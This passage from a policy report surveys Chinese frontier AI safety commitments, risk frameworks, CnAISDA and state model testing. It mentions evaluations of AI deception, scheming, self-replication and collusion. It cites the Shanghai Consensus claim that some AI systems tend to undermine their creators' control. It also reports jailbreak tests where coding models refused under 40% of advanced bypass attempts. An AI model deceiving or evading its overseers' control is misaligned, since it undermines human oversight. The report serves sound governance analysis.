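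The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, focus on extreme risks. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess risks and when they might not deploy a model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks but wanted regulation to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

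| | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | An industry alliance under MIIT | The British and South Korean governments |
| Main concern | Safe and reliable products | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines, with no promise to stop | Thresholds, and steps to take on reaching them |
| What companies publish | Abilities, limits and risks of their models | A safety framework |
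| Data and infrastructure | More comprehensive | Less comprehensive |
| Open release | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific line |

### Do Chinese and Western developers agree?

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that there is a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading Chinese and Western developers. Both groups promise red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, and an internal safety organisation. Some of the wording is identical, so Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text.

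Singer sees the companies' safety commitments as part of a pattern in which China often launches a domestic version of an international idea shortly before joining the international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023. Singer also expects the ministry's backing to give the commitments weight. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups wrote recommendations and a pledge that later formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

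Singer's article also contains the best objection to his argument, which is that the Chinese text leaves out red lines and what to do when a model reaches them, the main subject of the Seoul commitments. Singer suggests that Beijing, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, didn't want to appear to over-regulate AI. He may well be right, but the omission means that the two groups agree on testing and not on what result should stop a release.

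In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. Companies outside China also had an uneven record of meeting the Seoul commitments.

The point about DeepSeek is weaker than it looks. A reader's comment under the article objects that the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been able to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they carried out the first round. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) partly supports the comment, since it says the association's members are making the pledge. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness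 in China* that five companies outside the original group signed the framework. They add that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing the results.

The July text added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and committed companies to assessing how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", which brought it closer to the Seoul commitments on misuse. But it dropped the line about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, the closest the first version came to addressing loss of control. CAICT planned to put the commitments into practice through company disclosures and testing.

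### Red lines and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, filled much of the gap left by the commitments when it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a 2024 paper from the laboratory, had introduced the framework's two thresholds. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching one. The paper presented the yellow line as an extension of existing schemes such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies, so the Western influence is explicit in this case.

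The thresholds sort models into three zones. Developers can deploy green models with standard measures. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and specific authorisation, and red models need restrictions on deployment or even on further development. Under the framework, developers should also analyse risk before training, before release and after release.

The accompanying test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas:

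- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. According to the report, limits in its methods may have affected the results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., February 2026) assessed five areas in more detail, with more attention to agents. Version 2.0 of the framework, released in July, has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

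Before 2025, Chinese testers had done little work on deception or weapons of mass destruction. According to Elmgren et al., the laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI safety institute. This is better evidence of convergence in function than the company pledges are, because people in two countries were looking for the same dangers with the same tools. But the framework doesn't bind any company, and the laboratory can't stop a company from releasing a model rated red.

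### A biological threshold, step by step

One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Developers rely on tests to detect this risk in advance. Zhang and colleagues name two tests that the framework prescribes: WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks.

Suppose a company treats 65% on both tests as its yellow line. The figures here are invented.

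1. **Before training.** The company extrapolates from smaller models and predicts a score of about 60%. It goes ahead, but prepares for a higher result.
2. **Before release.** The finished model scores 71% and 68%, so it is yellow. The company now checks users' identities, filters questions and answers, and supervises where customers deploy the model.
3. **A closer look.** The company gives beginners a harmless task that resembles part of the work on a pathogen. Those with the model do no better than those with a search engine, so the model stays yellow and goes on sale with its safeguards.
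4. **The successor.** A year later, a stronger model guides most of the beginners through the task. The barrier really has fallen. The company suspends release, reduces the risk if it can, and tests again.

The safeguards in the second step work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Most of China's best-known developers publish their models' weights, so a framework designed for closed models fits them badly.

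### Z.ai's framework for open weights

In November 2026, Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written with Concordia (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It seems to be the only framework of this kind that a major Chinese AI company has published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already noted that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assesses risk. By contrast, the AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* entry found no safety framework at Moonshot.

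| Zone | What happens to an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Green | The developer publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Release is restricted or staged, for example to vetted researchers first or only through an API |
| Red | The developer suspends release; if the weights are already public, others have to limit the damage |

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after retraining it. In the biology example, a model that scored 60% as released but 70% after an attacker's fine-tuning would count as yellow. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since an attacker can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. Methods that try to make a trained model forget such material are much weaker. Researchers have undone some of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten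 unrelated examples.

A model's zone depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. This is sensible in theory, but it relies on an overall judgement and has no pass mark, so a company that wants to release a model could persuade itself that society is resilient enough.

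The framework also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, although the red lines it borrows include that risk. The stated reason is a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. That seems a little too relaxed, because if a model began to evade its operators, a company could shut down its own copies but not those others had downloaded.

### Three companies in 2026

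Z.ai tried a staged release before it published its rules for such releases. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which Axios compared with the American models in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The vulnerabilities Axios described included some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first gave access to vetted security partners in controlled settings. It then broadened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

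Z.ai argued for eventual release on the grounds that defenders need strong models too. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and the model-hosting company Hugging Face had already used an earlier GLM model to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were public. The staged release gave defenders a useful head start but did not limit who could eventually get the model.

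Moonshot tried to change the model itself in the successor to Kimi K3. The British and American government testers had examined Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot still released the weights.

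Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training material and reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), which summarised a Reuters report, the filtered model scored 81% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The filtered model therefore failed about twice as often, but it was still better at attacks than the previous Kimi.

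Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would push the limit of cyber ability further. This allows each new Kimi to be more dangerous than the last, as long as a stronger model exists elsewhere, but it is still a real sacrifice for a company. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the weights would follow by 4 November. A week earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, so Moonshot may also have been thinking of the regulator.

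On 13 October, ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Lü (2026), in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*, reports that Yan Lin leads the department and answers to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, and that it will absorb the existing Responsible AI team and part of the chat team. The department is meant to make agents safer and guard against frontier risks such as AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

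Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that no other Chinese frontier laboratory has such a department. If so, none of the 17 companies that promised specialised safety teams created one for almost two years. Seed set out to recruit ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). That is a modest number for a company of ByteDance's size. The department is separate from the data and safety unit that ByteDance reportedly formed in August, which works mainly on data for its models, according to TechNode.

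All three companies acted without a published legal order. Two of them acted on cyberattack risks, where models' capabilities had already been demonstrated. No comparable Chinese decision about biological risks or loss of control has become public.

### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere for risks related to cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Models with stronger dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards get a higher Risk Index.

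*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports the results for the third quarter of 2025. Over a year, the highest risk index reached by any model to date rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The GPT and Claude families' indices stayed low. In cyber offence, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, which suggests that some Chinese developers had improved their safeguards by then.

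Trends in safety against misuse and loss of control had diverged by the first quarter of 2026. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform could account for some of that increase, so the August figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

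The split that Concordia found in May fits companies' incentives. Registration tests whether a chatbot refuses bad requests, and a model that helps a criminal embarrasses its maker at once. No one in China requires developers to show that a model won't evade supervision. But the platform also tests Western models, so Chinese incentives can't fully explain the split.

Concordia has a conflict of interest because it co-wrote both Chinese frameworks and now scores the models of developers it works with, including Z.ai. Still, its findings have been unflattering to the industry, and few other organisations track Chinese models over time.

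### From promises to duties in Europe and California

The European Union and California have turned similar promises into something closer to law. Zhang and colleagues compare the rules in detail.

| | Chinese commitments | EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | California SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | Binding on large frontier developers since January 2026 |
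| Main risks | Product safety, data security, misuse | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models that evade control |
| Risk levels | Baselines that each company sets | Tiers based on measurable abilities, at least one of them not yet reached | Thresholds in the developer's own framework |
| Fastest deadline for reporting an incident | None | Two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, for imminent risk of death or serious injury |

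A company can decline to sign the EU Code, but it must then show another way that it meets the AI Act. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

These rules are weaker than the table may suggest, because developers still write much of the framework themselves. A company could set undemanding thresholds and comply with SB 53 by following them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the main Western companies in July 2026 and found that their frameworks had become fuller as legal deadlines approached, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. It also urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

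China has no equivalent of the California rule that lets regulators hold a company to its written safety commitments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on their reporting problems to the government in time.

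Zhang and colleagues see "emerging global convergence" around frontier safety policies and recommend that China make them compulsory. They argue that the policies would fit China's emergency system, which already has phases for prevention and early warning. The convergence is still incomplete, since Europe and California require such policies while China has only proposals. The EU rules may bind some Chinese developers before any Chinese law does, because they also apply to providers of powerful open models on the European market.

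### The five questions applied to company commitments

1. **Legal force.** None in China, for either the commitments or the two frameworks. MIIT's backing puts some pressure on signatories, and earlier pledges from the same alliance did lead to regulation.
2. **Target.** The commitments are mostly about reliable products and data security. The Shanghai framework covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, while Z.ai's leaves loss of control aside.
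3. **Timing.** The commitments call for tests before release. The Shanghai framework starts before training and can restrict further development, which makes it the closest Chinese counterpart to the limits that MIRI and ControlAI want.
4. **Who checks.** Mainly the company itself. Concordia and foreign government institutes test some models from outside, but they can't refuse a release.
5. **Evidence of use.** Z.ai staged a release and Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability. There is no public case of a Chinese company cancelling a model because it crossed a red line.

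## The China AI Safety and Development Association and state testing of models

A company that tests its own models has a reason to be lenient, so it matters who else tests them. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, does not appear to test models. Several of its members test them under their own names, and the regulator also tests them, but much of this testing covers different dangers from those the British and American institutes test for.

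### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023 at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. China sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the summit's declaration. The signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on the safety of frontier AI.

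According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), China was not among the countries that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes. Six months later the US Commerce Department convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not a formal member.

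Observers disagreed about why China was not in the network. Chinese ministries may have been slow to create an unfamiliar kind of body, or the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries. Chinese officials may also have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina leaves the question open but thinks the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network as an American effort to standardise model testing within the West and keep China out.

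In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews to trace Chinese efforts to create an AI safety institute. In June 2024, Chinese speakers at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) welcomed the idea of a national institute. The next month, the Communist Party leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Several groups then seem to have competed to become the national institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute.

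CnAISDA launched with official support on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reported that more than 150 people registered on site (*“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, 2025). Xue Lan, the institute's head, introduced the association as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes elsewhere and said it would represent China in dialogue with them.

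The document shared at the launch called for scientific consensus on red lines and for the means to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Singer and colleagues reproduce it in English and Chinese. The English text proposes early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text asks only for early warnings about such systems. Setting thresholds would require deciding in advance what triggers a warning. The difference may be no more than loose translation.

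### Eight institutions and no office

DigiChina found eight member institutions on the association's website. Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation do academic research. BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are state-backed research institutes that also evaluate models. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), belong to the industry ministry, MIIT.

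CCID is an unusual member because it provides services to industry bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association and has played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might handle administration or represent economic development interests among members who mostly care about safety.

The association's best-known figures have warned about AI for years. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computing, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council and co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's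 main public spokesperson, although her name didn't appear on its website in mid-2025.

CnAISDA's legal status is unclear. DigiChina saw no clear sign that it was a government office, and no director had been announced. Singer and colleagues guessed that its sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. A month later Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the commission, publicly confirmed that the members had founded it "with the support of the government", which fits the guess but doesn't prove it. If the commission is the sponsor, the association is outside both the CAC and MIIT, the two bodies with most influence over Chinese AI companies.

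Late in 2025, Elmgren and colleagues still found no dedicated staff, separate budget or Chinese-language website for the association. Its address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua. By comparison, the British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

The association's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is more accurate than the English name because the founders built a network of existing institutions. Singer and colleagues think this spared the government from choosing among the competing groups. They suggest that the founders may have preferred "association" in English to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, though Fu used "Network" in an English newspaper article. The English name also puts safety before development, reversing the Chinese order, probably to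 suit what each audience wants to hear.

### Compared with the British and American institutes

Canada, France and India also spread the work of their institutes across existing organisations, so China's structure is not unusual. Comparing China with Britain and the United States is more revealing because their institutes do the most testing. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, keeping many of its core functions.

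| Function | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | CnAISDA itself | CnAISDA's members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes, including biological and cyber abilities | Yes, including biological and cyber abilities | None known | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI test models |
| Access before release | By arrangement with developers | By arrangement; a 2026 order seeks up to 30 days for the government | None known | No known legal right to it |
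| Research | Yes, for example on safety cases | Yes | No research team of its own | Extensive |
| Standards | Shares test methods and software | Part of its remit | Calls for international cooperation | CAICT helps to write them |
| Advice to government | From inside the government | From inside the government | Through experts who already advise the state | CAICT and CCID serve MIIT |
| Representation abroad | Founding member of the international network | First chair of the network | Main purpose | Their own contacts, such as BAAI's joint testing with Singapore |

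The last column lists Chinese equivalents for much of what the British institute does. But China has no single body with both the expertise to look for dangerous abilities and access to companies' models. The CAC gets access through registration but isn't required to look for these abilities, and the institutes that know how to look for them have no known right to see a company's unreleased model.

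The British and American bodies can't block a release on their own authority either. The regulator that ControlAI proposes could.

### Two summers in Shanghai

CnAISDA organised its most prominent event, a three-hour session on development and safety, at the July 2025 World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The speakers included Yao, Xue, and the foreign Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At the event, Huo confirmed the government's support and the association released the revised company commitments.

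Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the session that people might misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered this significant because CAICT tests models and helps write standards. Elmgren and colleagues add that panels covered the technical verification of agreements and the systemic risks of AI agents, and that these ideas were probably new to many listeners.

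A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a smaller, closed-door evening meeting on evaluation, standards and cooperation. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance described it in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The co-hosts included Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu leads. The programme was more technical than the one in Paris, where much of the discussion concerned the gap between rich and poor countries. Experts may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders cannot judge what such a meeting achieves.

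Both events fit the purpose Xue announced in Paris. Neither is publicly known to have produced a test result, a standard or a joint evaluation with a foreign institute.

### WAICO as a possible replacement

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, with Shanghai as its tentative seat. That September, when the organisation was still only a proposal, Geopolitechs predicted that it would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance and "mirror" the British, French and American institutes. Geopolitechs also expected the CAC to keep to its domestic rules.

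It became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that would promote cooperation and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) calls the agreement a treaty. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, but no major Western democracy.

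President Xi Jinping presented WAICO the next day in his first keynote speech at the World AI Conference. He called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). CCTV News reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. In September, China's ambassador to the United Nations promoted WAICO in the Security Council. CnAISDA does not appear in Xinhua's account of the speech.

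By November WAICO had a treaty, 38 founding members and a seat, but it was still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, making China the first country to do so. Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman told Xinhua that Beijing would push to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

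China's promises give a clearer idea of what WAICO will do. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Alvin Wang Graylin lists 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. He offers two interpretations of WAICO. The first is that China wants to set standards and create dependence before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. The second is that the programme overlaps so closely with the UN's own plans for developing countries that the two could merge. He thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do.

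Geopolitechs was right about WAICO's political weight, since Xi has endorsed it, the foreign minister signed for it and diplomats promote it. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes the whole conference as a pitch for China's model of global AI governance, and WAICO was its centrepiece.

The second part of the prediction has not come true. WAICO is much larger than CnAISDA, but nothing in its announced programme resembles the work of a safety institute, and the countries with the most active institutes are not members. A British tester who found something alarming in a Chinese model would still do better to contact Tsinghua than WAICO. CnAISDA held its closed meeting two days after the signing ceremony, so WAICO hasn't taken over contacts between safety experts.

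### Who tests Chinese models

Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy and wrote another part of the same collection, thinks Shanghai builds the technical systems for testing, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. In his view, foreigners who looked for a single Chinese institute were asking the wrong question.

| Body | Link to CnAISDA | What it tests | Power over a release |
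|---|---|---|---|
| CAC and its provincial offices | None known | Content of public chatbots, before launch | Can withhold registration |
| CAICT | Member | Coding models, AI phones, agents and more | None known; issues certificates |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Member | General ability, and severe risks such as deception and weapons | None known |
| BAAI | Member | Model safety, partly with Singapore | None known |
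| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Not on the member list, though its director Zeng Yi is one of the association's experts | Severe risks, through its ForesightSafety Bench | None known |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | None known | Building a new benchmark under MIIT | None known |

Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest of these technically. It trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. But Triolo points out that the laboratory competes with the companies it would have to judge. He also finds little public evidence that it can demand access to a model before its release, or that its findings influence the regulator.

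Late in 2025 the laboratory and two partners published PACEbench, a test of whether models can carry out realistic cyberattacks. AI Safety in China reports that seven leading models succeeded at some simple attacks on a single weakness but did much worse against networks of several machines. None got past working defences such as a web application firewall, and the researchers concluded that the threat was not yet significant. By August 2026 Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights because of what the model could do to real software, so reassuring results of this kind clearly go out of date quickly.

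Take a coding model that a Chinese company wants to offer as a public chatbot and also publish with open weights. Its path through this system would look roughly like this:

1. **Before launch.** The provincial office and the CAC test the chatbot's answers, mostly for prohibited content. They may never ask it to break into a computer.
2. **Launch day.** The company opens the chatbot and publishes the weights. It may have consulted Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT first, but no known rule makes it do so.
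3. **The following months.** CAICT downloads the weights and finds that the model writes working attack code. Concordia's monitoring platform may find the same thing, and so may the British and American institutes.
4. **The result.** CAICT rates the model a high risk. The company can improve the next version, but anyone who wants the old one already has it.

Registration could close this gap if the CAC involved CAICT or the laboratory in the first step. The necessary institutions and registration process already exist, but no published rule connects them.

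### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through the industry alliance AIIA. Its most detailed results come from 2025, when it tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

According to *AI Safety in China*, the models did three kinds of task: writing code from a description, rewriting existing code, and explaining code in words. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

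The models performed poorly on the misuse tests. Non-experts got functional attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced methods to get past the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted malicious rewriting in 53.7% of cases. The seriousness of these results depends partly on how much of the code a beginner could have copied from the internet. Even so, the finding that most of these models lacked adequate safeguards seems sound, and it came from an institute whose parent ministry wants these companies to succeed.

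CAICT's report includes the results for the two high-risk models, but most results are anonymous, according to ChinAI. A bank choosing a coding assistant therefore can't tell which models to avoid. The developers presumably know how their own models scored, and CAICT may need to protect them so that they keep taking part in its tests.

The same report describes other tests. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes out before it answers, which they called a new kind of content risk. An unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful output three times as often under attack. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly.

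CAICT compared Chinese and foreign tests in a report. It found that they use similar methods, but that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests mostly check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. This is unusually direct evidence from an official source, and it supports the claim that the tests share techniques much more than the claim that they share aims. The report does not cover biological or chemical weapons, although CAICT's head had warned about them in Shanghai four months earlier.

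For 2026 CAICT invited companies to register voluntarily, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. ChinAI picked out one test from each of the five categories:

- **Models:** the safety of coding models.
- **Platforms:** the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models.
- **Applications:** the safety of AI smartphones.
- **AI used for security:** how well agents automate security work.
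- **Infrastructure:** an "AI coding autonomy rate".

The last could matter for the transition plans, since measuring how much programming AI does without people would help show how close it is to building its own successors. The title alone doesn't establish that CAICT means it that way. Detailed results of the 2026 round don't seem to be public. When they are, they will be hard to interpret, because registration is voluntary and a company can choose not to register its weakest product.

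### A second benchmark under MIIT

On 13 July 2026 another body under the same ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help build its own safety benchmark, with applications due the next day. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre thought existing frameworks didn't meet complex governance needs. That criticism appears to cover CAICT's benchmark, which was already two years old.

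The new one will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unexpected input to see what breaks. Its aims include fewer invented facts and data leaks, and better resistance to prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

According to Chen, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The registration standard also covers 31 risks in five categories, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the centre is using the same list, companies will have a common way to check whether they comply with rules they already face, but the benchmark will leave out weapons and loss of control.

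### A front, a coalition or a beginning

Some observers see CnAISDA mainly as a diplomatic front. Geopolitechs wrote after the Paris summit that it was a loose network without a secretariat rather than a concrete organisation. Its founders say its purpose is to represent China abroad, and for months most Chinese people would have struggled to read its website. Singer and colleagues also think the government supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. There is good evidence for this view, including the association's record since 2025.

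The word "front" suggests that the people involved don't mean what they say, which is much harder to believe. Yao, Xue and Zeng warned about catastrophic risks before the association existed, and Yao did so in Shanghai as well as abroad. In July 2025 Yao, Xue and Fu joined Hinton and Bengio in signing the Shanghai Consensus, which said some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. According to Singer and colleagues, experts wanted such a body and persuaded the state that it would be useful. The first two readings are compatible, since the association gave the experts a platform and the government a representative.

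It is harder to tell how far the experts' concern has spread. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi's 2026 speech contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but the contributor who noticed it doubted that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way foreign safety researchers do. Triolo returned from Shanghai convinced that China had settled whether it needs dedicated safety institutions. Graylin attended the same conference and heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They probably met different people. Triolo's evidence comes largely from the institutes, and Graylin's from companies and contacts near the regulators, who have more say over which models reach the public.

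Elmgren and colleagues offer the most hopeful reading, that CnAISDA could grow into something more important. Britain's institute grew out of an earlier task force, but that task force had money and staff, and CnAISDA had neither when Elmgren and colleagues examined it. Its member institutions are developing the testing skills, and the association has no visible control over them. If China does create a real institute, it might build one around Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT and leave CnAISDA to handle the foreign meetings. A budget line, a director or a right to see models before release would be the first good evidence that the association is becoming more than a platform.

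American policy also limits what CnAISDA can do as a platform. In March 2025, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. Elmgren and colleagues expect the listing to discourage technical exchanges, though it doesn't forbid conversation. British and Singaporean testers have more freedom to engage, and the British institute had already approached Chinese organisations before CnAISDA's launch.

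### The five questions applied to CnAISDA and state testing

1. **Legal force.** CnAISDA has no known legal powers. CAICT's tests are voluntary, and the new benchmark under MIIT has no announced legal force.
2. **Target.** CnAISDA's launch document covers catastrophic and existential risks. CAICT tests mainly for cyber misuse, faults and compliance with Chinese rules, while Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng Yi's institute look at the dangers that worry the Western planners.
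3. **Timing.** Apart from registration, the known tests mostly examine models that developers have already released. No state body is known to check a model before or during training.
4. **Who checks.** State-backed institutes do, some of which develop models themselves or answer to a ministry that promotes the industry. Only the CAC can refuse a public launch.
5. **Evidence of use.** CAICT has published ratings for 15 models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has published several rounds of tests. For CnAISDA there are meetings and documents, but no known evaluation and no known case in which its advice changed a model or a rule.

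## Measures adopted in part or not at all

A Chinese company that trains a very powerful model doesn't have to tell the government unless it makes the model available to the public. Most of the transition plans would require it to report the model either way. Between them, the plans also include limits on publishing the most dangerous models, accident reporting, slower development and an agreement between the United States and China. By late 2026 China had partly adopted some of these measures, though usually through rules written for another purpose.

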